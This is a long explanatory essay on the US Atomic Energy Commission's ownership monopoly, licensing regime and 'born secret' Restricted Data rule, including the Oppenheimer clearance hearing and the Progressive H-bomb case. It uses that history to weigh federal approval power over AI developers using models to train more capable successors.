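# The US Atomic Energy Commission as a precedent for federal approval power over self-improving AI

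## Background: the Commission and the question about AI

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (the AEC, or the Commission) was a five-member civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear programs from January 1947 to January 1975. It made nuclear weapons, owned the material that went into them, ran national laboratories, promoted nuclear power and, after 1954, licensed private reactors and judged their safety. Congress voted in 1974 to break it up, giving its safety work to one new agency and its research and weapons work to another.

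AI has revived discussion of the Commission. Developers now use their AI models to help build the next ones, and some lawmakers and scholars want to require them to get permission from a federal body first. Several cite nuclear regulation as the model. But the Commission held many powers, and a proposal can adopt one without the others.

### Fissionable material and the Army's plants

Nuclear reactors and atomic bombs both depend on fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus when a particle called a neutron strikes it. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, and if enough of these split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. A reactor controls the reaction to produce steady heat for a power station, while a bomb lets it grow into an explosion. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 used the term "fissionable material" for substances that can sustain such a reaction, chiefly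 plutonium and enriched uranium. Uranium ore is a source material, which a plant can turn into fissionable material with a great deal of work.

That work was the hard step in making a bomb. Only about 1 part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that can sustain the reaction, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using a difference in weight of little more than one percent. The alternative was to use plutonium. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element, but this meant building the reactors first and then processing intensely radioactive fuel.

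Most of the money for the wartime bomb program went to the hardest part of the work, producing fissionable material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the program's total cost through the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, cost $390 million. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapons, cost $74 million. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that about 80 percent of the money went to the plants that produced fissionable material. He argues that Germany never came close to a bomb because it never moved from laboratory work to this kind of industrial production, although its scientists were not very far behind in their understanding.

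President Harry Truman (1945), in his *Special Message to the Congress on Atomic Energy*, reported that scientists almost unanimously thought the essential theory behind the atomic bomb was already widely known, and that foreign research could catch up in time. A law could not make this knowledge secret again, but it could control the few enormous plants that made fissile material and everything they produced.

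In the autumn of 1945 the Army held those plants. Its Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves, had employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and it kept control of the nuclear program for sixteen months after the war. Groves closed or idled the less efficient uranium units, kept Hanford's three reactors running and set Los Alamos to producing a stockpile of bombs. American policymakers expected a largely civilian commission to take over, and the Department of Energy's online history of the project says Groves's strategy in the meantime was to "hold the line". Truman warned Congress, however, that many of the people who kept the plants running were thinking of leaving, largely because they did not know what national policy would be.

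### The dispute over who should inherit them

In his message of October 3, 1945, Truman asked for an Atomic Energy Commission that would take over the government's plants, mineral deposits and stockpiles. The same body would also conduct research for military, industrial, scientific and medical purposes, license others to use its property, and write the security rules for all of this. Truman granted that the measures might seem "drastic and far reaching".

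On the same day, Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. The May-Johnson bill proposed a part-time commission of nine members with a strong military presence. An administrator and a deputy would run the agency from day to day, and serving military officers could fill both posts. Security breaches carried up to ten years in prison and a fine. Gosling gives the fine as $100,000, while the science writer Daniel Garisto, in an article for the American Physical Society, gives it as $10,000. Groves testified for the bill together with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime research effort. They argued that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. May at first allowed a single day of hearings.

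Many of the people who had built the bomb were appalled. By Garisto's account, they mainly argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy rules would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control. But Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, supported the bill, and loyalty to him divided his old laboratory. Even so, by the end of October the four main project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The bill's opponents found allies including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, according to the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May had already given way and added a second day of hearings, on October 18.

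One of the scientists' objections to Army control would have applied even if civilians had replaced the officers. The physicist Leo Szilard brought the House Military Affairs Committee a petition from scientists' groups at Chicago and Oak Ridge. The petitioners complained that the commission and its administrator would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because their own security regulations could stop critics from learning what they had done.

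Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held the bill up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support for it before the end of November. On December 20 Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill with five full-time civilian commissioners. Groves thought the McMahon bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he objected to civilians keeping the finished weapons. He also expected more eminent people to serve if the job were part-time.

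President Truman sided with McMahon on most of this. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) asked for an all-civilian commission, preferably with three members rather than five, and for the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material. He judged the drawbacks of a government monopoly "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own or make it. Both bills in Congress included such a monopoly, and the two camps were fighting over who should run it.

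Then, in February 1946, news broke that Soviet agents had been collecting atomic information in Canada, and Congress added a strict secrecy clause to the bill. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, the House went further in June, requiring the FBI to investigate every employee with access to the secret information and raising the penalty for misusing it or spying to death or life imprisonment. The Senate had passed its version by voice vote on June 1, and the House passed its own on July 20 by 265 votes to 79. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington for complete civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson in *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

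Hinnershitz describes the outcome as a broad success for the scientists, with looser restrictions on sharing knowledge. Furry's verdict seems more accurate on secrecy. The bill the scientists defeated had threatened ten years in prison, while the one they helped pass allowed execution for the most serious offenses.

### What "civilian control" meant

Civilian control, the slogan of the winning side, meant that a civilian agency took over the manufacture of bombs as well as peaceful work. The armed forces kept a role through a Military Liaison Committee, which the Senate added to the bill, and former officers could sit on the Commission itself. Lewis Strauss, one of the first five members, had been a rear admiral.

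The phrase also did not permanently settle who would hold the weapons. The Act allowed the President to direct the Commission to deliver them to the armed forces. In *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the website The President and the Bomb, Wellerstein distinguishes custody, meaning physical access to a weapon, from the authority to use it, which the Act did not address. Under Truman, the Commission kept almost the whole stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military obtained custody of nearly every weapon, but it still needed the President's direct or delegated authority to use one.

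Civilian control meant that civilians chosen by the President and confirmed by the Senate led the organization. It did not determine who would check their decisions. The Act gave that job mainly to a new committee of Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

Congress knew that it was legislating half blind. The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), declared in the opening section that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined". It returned to the subject more than once over the next three decades. The main dates are these:

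- **August 1, 1946.** Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act, which creates the Commission.
- **January 1, 1947.** The Commission takes over the nuclear program from the Army.
- **1954.** Congress passes a second Atomic Energy Act, which opens nuclear power to private companies under Commission licenses.
- **1974.** Congress votes to break up the Commission, largely because the same agency was promoting nuclear power and judging its safety.
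- **January 1975.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) takes over research, production and weapons, and becomes part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

### Self-improving AI and the power to approve it

Self-improving AI means AI systems that do much of the research and training that produces more capable AI systems. A successor model is one that a developer builds with the help of an existing model to replace or surpass that model.

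In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, with people still supervising, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). That month its rival OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

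Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some use the term whenever AI gives any feedback on improving a model, and others reserve it for AI that improves models with no human help. Legislators writing a statute would have to choose a definition. Under the loose one, the practice is years old, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press. A permit rule based on that definition would cover almost any serious developer, while one based on the strict definition would probably have covered nobody in September 2026. Speed complicates the choice. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit critical of the race to build such systems, argues that development accelerates as AI does more of the work, which would leave an agency less time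 to review each model before its successor was ready.

Approval authority is the legal power to decide whether a given AI training project may go ahead. If Congress requires developers to get permission before using AI systems to train more capable successors, should one agency hold that power? The Commission is an obvious precedent, but it is hard to draw lessons from because three of its features, which are often conflated, could each have caused its troubles.

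Under an ownership monopoly, only the government may own a material or facility, even if others are allowed to use it. This was the rule for fissionable material in 1946. Licensing is milder, because private parties may own and act, but only with an agency's permission and on its conditions. A federal permit for training successor models would be licensing, and the developers would keep their models and computers.

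Another is the dual mandate, a legal duty on one agency both to promote an activity and to regulate its safety. An agency can be the only licensing body in its field without such a duty, as the NRC has been since 1975. Congress took promotion away from the nuclear regulator but did not set up a second regulator to share the licensing. If the Commission made poor judgments about reactors because it wanted more of them built, that counts against giving an AI regulator the job of promoting AI. It is much weaker evidence on whether a second agency should also have to approve each training project.

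The Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners were objecting to secrecy in 1945. Their complaint would apply to any agency that could withhold the evidence behind its own decisions, even one that owned nothing and promoted nothing.

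## What the 1946 Act made exclusive

Under the 1946 Act, only the ban on private ownership of fissionable material had no exceptions. For possession, plants and research, Congress either wrote exemptions or let the Commission give permission. Lawyers and historians commonly describe the Act more broadly, as a government monopoly over atomic energy. For example, according to the abstract of *Nuclear Power*, a Michigan Law Review article on liability for accidents, private persons could neither own nor possess fissionable material or the facilities for producing and using it.

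### What only the government could own

Section 4 made the Commission the exclusive owner of facilities for producing fissionable material, including any important component designed for them. Others could own a facility only if it was useful for research and the Commission judged it too small to produce enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time".

Section 5 gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. If a private laboratory lawfully produced plutonium in an experiment it had paid for itself, the plutonium became government property. The Commission could let the laboratory keep possession, but had to pay "just compensation" for the title. The Commission set the price, and owners who thought it too low received half of it and could sue for more.

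The Commission could enlarge this category on its own. Fissionable material included any substance the Commission determined could release substantial energy through a chain reaction, so it could bring a new material under government ownership without new legislation. It needed the President's approval to add to the list of source materials, such as uranium and thorium, even though its powers over them were weaker.

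### What needed permission

James Newman was counsel to the Senate committee that drafted the Act. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, he and Miller explain that Congress divided the field into activities and tried to give each a control "no more drastic than its character requires". Controls on producing bomb material were among the strictest, while most other activities came under some form of licensing.

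The Act regulated uranium ore less strictly. Prospectors needed no license to look for it or dig it up. Once the ore was out of the ground, anyone selling, receiving or exporting it needed a license, unless the Commission considered the quantity unimportant. The Commission could guarantee prices to miners, and it could not demand reports that it thought would discourage people from searching for new deposits. But it could requisition ore, and the Act reserved uranium on public land for the government. The country needed more uranium, so Congress wrote the rules to encourage private mining while letting the government track where the ore went.

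Section 7, on the use of atomic energy, required a license from the Commission to use fissionable material, or to make or export equipment that ran on it. Before licensing a new industrial or commercial use, the Commission had to conclude that the use was developed enough to have practical value, then write a report for the President estimating its social, political, economic and international effects. The President sent the report to Congress with recommendations. After Congress had been in session for 90 days, the Commission could issue licenses unless Congress had passed a law against them.

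The licenses ran for a fixed period, and the Commission could revoke them at any time. Licensees had to meet its safety standards and share technical information that would help others enter the field. The Commission could not give one company exclusive rights, and it had to refuse or restrict any license that might help a company build a private monopoly.

The main controls and the ordinary maximum penalties for willfully breaking them were as follows:

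| Activity | Rule for private parties | Ordinary maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a plant that makes fissionable material | Forbidden, except for small research facilities | 5 years and $10,000 |
| Holding fissionable material | Ownership forbidden; possession only with the Commission's authorization | 5 years and $10,000 |
| Making or acquiring equipment for producing it | License; research exempt | 5 years and $10,000 |
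| Making or acquiring an atomic weapon | Only with the Commission's authorization | 5 years and $10,000 |
| Trading uranium or thorium after mining | License; small quantities exempt | 2 years and $5,000 |
| Using fissionable material or atomic energy | License, after the report and 90-day wait; research and medical therapy exempt | 2 years and $5,000 |

The heavier penalties applied to activities closest to making a bomb, whether Congress controlled them through ownership or licensing. The maximum for any of these offenses rose to 20 years if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. For offenses in the first four rows, a jury could recommend death or life imprisonment if the offender meant to injure the United States. The death penalty therefore covered misuse of plants and material as well as secrets.

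### Patents

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in exchange for publishing how the invention works, and Congress did not want better ways to make plutonium published. The wartime program had still filed patent applications covering the bomb itself. Captain Robert Lavender, who handled patents for the government's wartime research office, told senators that he had expected outside scientists to file their own applications after the bomb went off, and he wanted the government to be first. He assured them that the papers were in separate safes at the Patent Office.

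Section 11 barred new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and it revoked existing patents with compensation. Inventors had to report new inventions of this kind within 60 days to the Commission, which could pay them an award. Newman and Miller argue that inventors lost little in practice because the government was the only lawful customer.

If an invention also had ordinary uses, its patent still covered them. Newman and Miller give the example of a high-vacuum pump used both in industry and in separating uranium. The patent holder kept its rights in industry, but the Commission could license a competitor to make the same pump for the uranium plants. The Act also let researchers use patented inventions in nuclear experiments. A physicist could build a copy of a patented cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, but could not sell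 a copy to another laboratory.

Inventors of civilian atomic devices could still patent them. The Commission could then declare a patent "affected with the public interest", which gave holders of section 7 licenses the right to use the invention for a reasonable royalty. A former assistant patent commissioner told a House committee that Congress had copied this section from the Soviet constitution. Medical users did not need a section 7 license, so they did not gain this right, and the inventor of an atomic cancer treatment could charge whatever patients would pay unless the Commission bought or condemned the patent. Newman and Miller attributed this gap to bad drafting.

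### A theorist, a university and a power company

The Act let institutions outside the Commission do atomic research, though people often say it gave the Commission exclusive control. Section 3 directed the Commission to make sure that private and public institutions kept doing research, and to support them with contracts and loans. Section 7 exempted research and development from licensing, and Congress defined the term broadly enough to include building and testing experimental equipment. Section 5 directed the Commission to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", but never enough to make a bomb. The Commission could meet its own needs first, and it had to refuse anyone who could not meet its safety standards or who, it thought, would use the material in a way that harmed national defense. How much these limits restricted researchers depended on what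 materials they needed.

A physicist who worked with pencil and paper needed no nuclear material, and the Commission had no power to decide whether the work went ahead. It could ask for reports on the work and inspect it, and the secrecy rules limited what the physicist could learn and publish. The Commission also paid for a good deal of research that it did not run. Its *Ninth Semiannual Report* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1951) put spending on basic physical research at more than $23 million for 1950–51, with a third going to universities and private institutions.

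A university that wanted a reactor depended on the Commission much more. In 1949 North Carolina State College recruited the physicist Clifford Beck from Oak Ridge. The following March, his *Proposal of a Nuclear Reactor at North Carolina State College* (Beck, 1950) called for a joint college and Commission reactor for teaching and research. It would be a 5-kilowatt "water boiler", a type that mixes the fuel into water. The college could own a reactor this weak because it could not make enough plutonium for a bomb, and it needed no license because it was for research. But it required enriched uranium, which only the Commission could supply.

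According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The First Temple of the Atom*, the news in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb strengthened the officials who wanted to release more information, and Beck's proposal gave them a concrete reason to do it. The Commission approved the project in October 1950 and declassified information on three low-power reactors in November. The university would pay about $150,000 for the reactor, not counting the building. Once the Commission was satisfied about safety and security, it would lend the university up to one kilogram of uranium-235.

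The college could not commit the money without early approval, but it did not yet have a complete design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission handled this problem. Its Reactor Safeguard Committee asked the college to describe the worst plausible accident and show how the design would prevent or limit it. The college pointed out that the reaction in a water boiler weakens sharply if it starts to run away, and added safety interlocks and very dense concrete shielding. Once the college had answered the main safety questions, the Commission signed a contract promising the fuel, and construction could begin. The Commission held back the fuel until the college had settled every remaining question and the reactor had passed a final inspection.

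The reactor started on September 5, 1953, and by then its capacity was 10 kilowatts. It was the first research reactor that an academic institution had designed, built and operated, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *State's On-Campus Nuclear Reactor* (2016).

The Commission had reviewed the project, set conditions and kept the power to stop it without a licensing requirement, because it owned the fuel. Even after the 1954 Act required new university reactors to have licenses, universities still needed the Commission to supply fuel. By 1955, 14 schools had applied for licenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Penn State University Breazeale Reactor*. Penn State dedicated its reactor that February but had no fuel until July, because the Commission had not yet worked out how to distribute and monitor it. The university received the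 fuel after President Eisenhower intervened. North Carolina State, meanwhile, had been running its reactor for two years when it got a license in October 1955. A law that exempted AI research from permits could leave an agency with similar leverage if the agency controlled the computers that researchers needed.

The 1946 Act effectively barred companies from owning commercial power stations fueled with natural or slightly enriched uranium. Such reactors make plutonium as they run, so the stations would also be production facilities, which only the Commission could own. A company could apply for a section 7 license after the report to Congress, but no license could cover an activity that produced fissionable material, except for research or the Commission's own production. The closest alternative the Act gave a utility was to buy surplus energy from the Commission's production plants.

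Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the 1946 law did not allow private, commercial use of atomic energy. This is accurate for private, commercial power stations, but the Commission could supply the radioactive byproducts of reactors to industry.

Several companies nevertheless approached the Commission in 1950 about using private money to build reactors that would produce both electricity and plutonium. The Commission welcomed the idea and agreed to study it, but cited shortages of staff, materials and laboratory space and the urgency of defense work. Congress would have had to change the law before a company could own a full-sized reactor of this type.

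### The record to 1954

The Commission's largest achievement under the monopoly was greatly expanding production of weapons material. It ran all its plants at full capacity in 1950, and that January Truman directed it to continue work on every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. Congress approved an extra $260 million for new plants that year and another $1.065 billion on January 2, 1951. The second sum alone was more than half the cost of the entire wartime program, before adjusting for inflation. The Commission chose a 200,000-acre site near the Savannah River in South Carolina for one group of plants and a site near Paducah, Kentucky, for another uranium enrichment plant. At the start of 1964 it had 14 reactors making plutonium, compared with the three the Army had built at Hanford during the war.

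Private companies did most of this work. The chemical company du Pont designed, built and operated the Savannah River plant, and Union Carbide ran the production plants at Oak Ridge and Paducah. Universities and companies also ran the Commission's laboratories. The Commission inherited this system from the Army and kept it because replacing experienced operators with government employees might have interrupted production. When it later considered running new projects itself, it decided each time that an experienced company would do the job faster. Its contractors had to accept frequent inspections, follow its safety and security rules and get permission before subcontracting.

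The Atomic Energy Commission also thought that the contracts would prepare industry for the end of the government monopoly, because companies were learning skills that they couldn't learn elsewhere due to secrecy. It acknowledged that this favored existing contractors, and said that it tried to bring in more companies. Government ownership of the plants had given a small group of private firms a head start in running reactors.

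The Commission was more generous with radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that doctors use to treat disease and scientists use to trace where a substance goes. The Army had begun shipping them from Oak Ridge in August 1946. Shipments within the United States rose from 945 in the first eleven months to 5,298 in the year ending June 1950. Of the 14,589 shipments made by the end of November 1950, 46 percent were for medical therapy. Researchers and hospitals working on cancer paid only the shipping charges for the longer-lived isotopes. Operators of an oil pipeline running north from Salt Lake City used radioactive antimony to mark the boundary between different fuels, so they knew when to switch the flow to another tank. By December 1950, 485 institutions in the United States and 175 abroad were using the Commission's isotopes. Isotopes came into wide use despite having a single supplier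 because the Commission wanted more customers and had little military need for the isotopes it supplied.

By 1954, no company was selling electricity from its own nuclear power station, partly because of the ownership rules and partly because of secrecy. Industry representatives told Congress in 1953 that they could make progress only if the government eased the restrictions on technical data, according to Walker and Wellock. Military work also took priority within the Commission's program. In 1950, its Knolls laboratory in New York State postponed work on a reactor meant to generate power and breed new fuel, and turned to a submarine reactor for the Navy.

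The monopoly probably did not delay nuclear power by much, however. Forecasters in the early 1950s saw no immediate need for nuclear power, and utilities remained cautious even after Congress opened the field in 1954. They worried about the cost, the risk of accidents and unanswered engineering questions. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build plants, and only two intended to do so without government help. A looser law in 1946 might have given more companies early experience with reactors, but it probably would not have produced many working power stations by 1954.

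The Act barred private parties from exporting fissionable material and Americans from producing it abroad, but no US law could control Soviet plants, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. A US permit for training AI models would likewise not bind developers outside American jurisdiction. Walker and Wellock argue that Cold War fears led Washington to restrict commercial uses of atomic energy in 1946, and that the same kind of fear led it to promote them by 1954. Officials had come to worry that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to develop practical nuclear power. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would drift toward the Soviet Union if it did so first.

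### Private ownership in 1964

The 1954 Act allowed companies to own power reactors under license, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In March 1963 the Commission itself proposed ending this rule. By the time the bill to end it passed, the government no longer needed all the production capacity it had built. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced cuts in plutonium and enriched uranium production, and the Commission picked four of its 14 plutonium reactors to shut down.

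On August 26, 1964, President Johnson signed the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-489* (1964), the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. "Special nuclear material" was the 1954 Act's name for what the 1946 Act had called fissionable material. The new law repealed the rule that the government owned all of it and gave up the title that the government held only because of that rule. Companies could now own the material, but only with a license from the Commission. Congress specified that the law did not reduce the Commission's existing power to regulate the material for safety and national security. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and said that the necessary government control would continue.

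Congress had replaced an ownership monopoly with licensing and left the same agency in charge. Private companies could already own both reactors and fuel when complaints about the Commission's safety judgments led to its breakup ten years later, so it is hard to blame the monopoly for those complaints.

The government had a financial reason to give up ownership of the fuel. In its report for 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) estimated that supplying power reactors under the old system might have tied up three or four billion dollars of public money by 1980. It expected private ownership to raise the cost of nuclear electricity slightly at first, by 0.2 to 0.4 mills per kilowatt-hour for most reactors (a mill is a tenth of a cent). The Commission kept its enrichment plants, and from 1969 companies could pay to have their own uranium enriched there. Leasing to power companies was to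 end on June 30, 1973, after which they would have to own their fuel.

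## Secrecy as a source of power

When Congress let companies own nuclear fuel in 1964, it kept the secrecy rules it had written in 1946 and loosened in 1954. These rules applied whether or not the government owned the fuel. They gave the Commission a say in who could work on nuclear technology and what people could publish about it, even if those people had never taken government money.

### Secret from birth

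Section 10 of the 1946 Act created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Data left the category only when the Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national defense.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody produces it, whereas ordinary classified information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. Specialists therefore call Restricted Data "born classified" or "born secret". Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that officials could only recognize that information fitted the definition of Restricted Data, or release it. The definition applied no matter who had produced the information, so a chemist at a private company who found a better way to enrich uranium would have created Restricted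 Data without ever seeing a government document. In theory, a person without a security clearance could even discover something and then have no right to possess it. The Act forbade passing the discovery on to people who were not authorized to receive it, but did not forbid making it.

Quist describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a program for restricting the spread of information. Senator McMahon's first draft restricted only "related technical information" and left basic scientific information free, but legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two. After news of Soviet spying in early 1946, they put nearly everything under control. They still told the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" and barred it from adding its own publication limits to research contracts. Because so much was controlled, what the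 public learned depended largely on what the Commission chose to release. In 1950, for example, it released information about three low-power reactors.

The penalties depended on what the person intended or had reason to expect. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced 20 years in prison, or in the worst cases death. Misusing a production plant for that purpose carried the same penalties. Someone who only had reason to believe that the data would be used in one of these ways faced up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution.

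The Commission could often restrict publication and research just by asking. In March 1950 it asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and all four did. They had been working under access permits, which the Commission had introduced in 1955 to let businesses see Restricted Data with civilian uses. In practice, these companies had come to need the Commission's permission to do the research as well.

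The 1954 Act loosened the test for releasing information. The Commission could now publish data if doing so posed no "undue risk", and it had to keep reviewing what was still secret. Congress kept the principle that the information was secret from birth.

### Clearances and the Oppenheimer hearing

Before the Commission could sign a research agreement or production contract, or issue a license to use atomic energy, the other party had to agree in writing to keep uncleared people away from Restricted Data. The FBI investigated each candidate's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Commission then decided whether giving that person access would endanger national security. The Commission could therefore veto individual employees of companies and universities, even if they had never leaked anything.

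Robert Oppenheimer was the best-known person to lose a clearance. From 1947 to 1952 he had chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine civilians that Congress created in the 1946 Act to advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman decided against its advice three months later.

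Oppenheimer was still a consultant to the Commission in December 1953, when its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, suspended his clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most of the charges concerned his past ties to Communists and his inconsistent accounts of a wartime approach about passing information to the Soviet Union. Another was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to pursue it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

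A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case behind closed doors in April and May 1954. The Commission's lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had no clearance, could not see. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On June 29, the day before the clearance was due to expire, the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. The majority opinion relied on his character and associations rather than his advice about the bomb. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, dissented.

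The Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 ruling against Oppenheimer had nothing to do with mishandling atomic secrets, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated it in December 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death in 1967. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she called the ruling the product of "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" and said that more evidence of bias had emerged since.

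The Restricted Data rule was only partly to blame for this. In the early 1950s other federal agencies also dismissed people over their politics, without any special law on atomic secrets. But the rule made a clearance essential to anyone who wanted to give informed advice on nuclear weapons. The Commission decided who had one, so it could end the career of an adviser who had disagreed with its program. Other advisers could see this, though nobody can measure how many became more careful as a result.

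### The Progressive case

In 1979, the government went to court for the first time to stop a publication under the Act. The Commission had been abolished four years earlier, and the Department of Energy had inherited its power over Restricted Data. The case shows that the rule remained in force after the agency closed, but it is not evidence of how the Commission itself behaved.

Howard Morland, a freelancer, wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for The Progressive, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. In February 1979, the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

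Morland said that his information was already public. According to a column in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers answered that the data would remain restricted even if some of it was his own original work. They argued that it was "not so surprising" for information to be born classified, since the same Act had made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. By then, companies had been allowed to own such material for nearly 15 years, so the secrecy rule had outlasted much of the monopoly the lawyers used to explain it.

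A court order that stops a publication in advance is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted one anyway on March 26. He believed it was the first of its kind in the country's history.

Judge Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop the bomb sooner. As an example, he cited a French team working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s, which left an elementary step out of its equation without any nuclear physicist noticing for about a year. He also thought the ideas were harder to find than the magazine claimed, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979,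 some 26 years by his count after the first American test.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make and called the difference between them a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but someone could correct the error later, whereas wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war. However, this reasoning would justify almost any restraint if the feared harm were large enough, however unlikely. He did also find that publication would cause direct and immediate damage by speeding up other countries' work.

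He had to explain why the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Those documents were historical, he wrote, and the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment. The "most vital difference" was that Congress had passed a law against disclosing Restricted Data. He also concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the law.

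The magazine asked Warren to reconsider the injunction after it emerged that two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three of the ideas that the government called the essential secret. Warren still kept the injunction on June 15. He ruled that the mistake did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign government had read them.

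The secret came out on September 16, when another Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter on the subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. It also dropped its case against a student newspaper in Berkeley, California. An appeals court lifted the injunction on September 28, and Morland's article appeared unchanged in The Progressive's November issue. In that issue the magazine's editors admitted that the article contained some technical errors, but said that the attempt to suppress it had led to the release of far more technical information than it contained.

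No higher court decided whether the government can stop someone from publishing information that the government never owned. Warren's decision does not bind other courts, and the injunction lasted about six months. The law is still in force, but since 1998 the Department of Energy has allowed only its Secretary or Deputy Secretary to declare privately produced information to be Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The first such declaration came in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

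### Applying the rule to AI research

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine whether Congress could classify AI research in a similar way. They compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and they think the government may need to control both.

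They see the Atomic Energy Act as a useful administrative precedent because it covers private and academic research and includes a procedure for releasing information once release is safe. But an AI agency could not rely on the Act for its authority. No existing law lets the government classify research simply because it is AI research, and courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize powers this important, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

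A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Mark and Scher argue that classifying research does not by itself restrain anyone, but that enforcing the classification against a researcher who wants to publish would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Officials could point to Hiroshima when they made that case about nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that officials had no comparable demonstration for AI, and that no clear precedent allowed a restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

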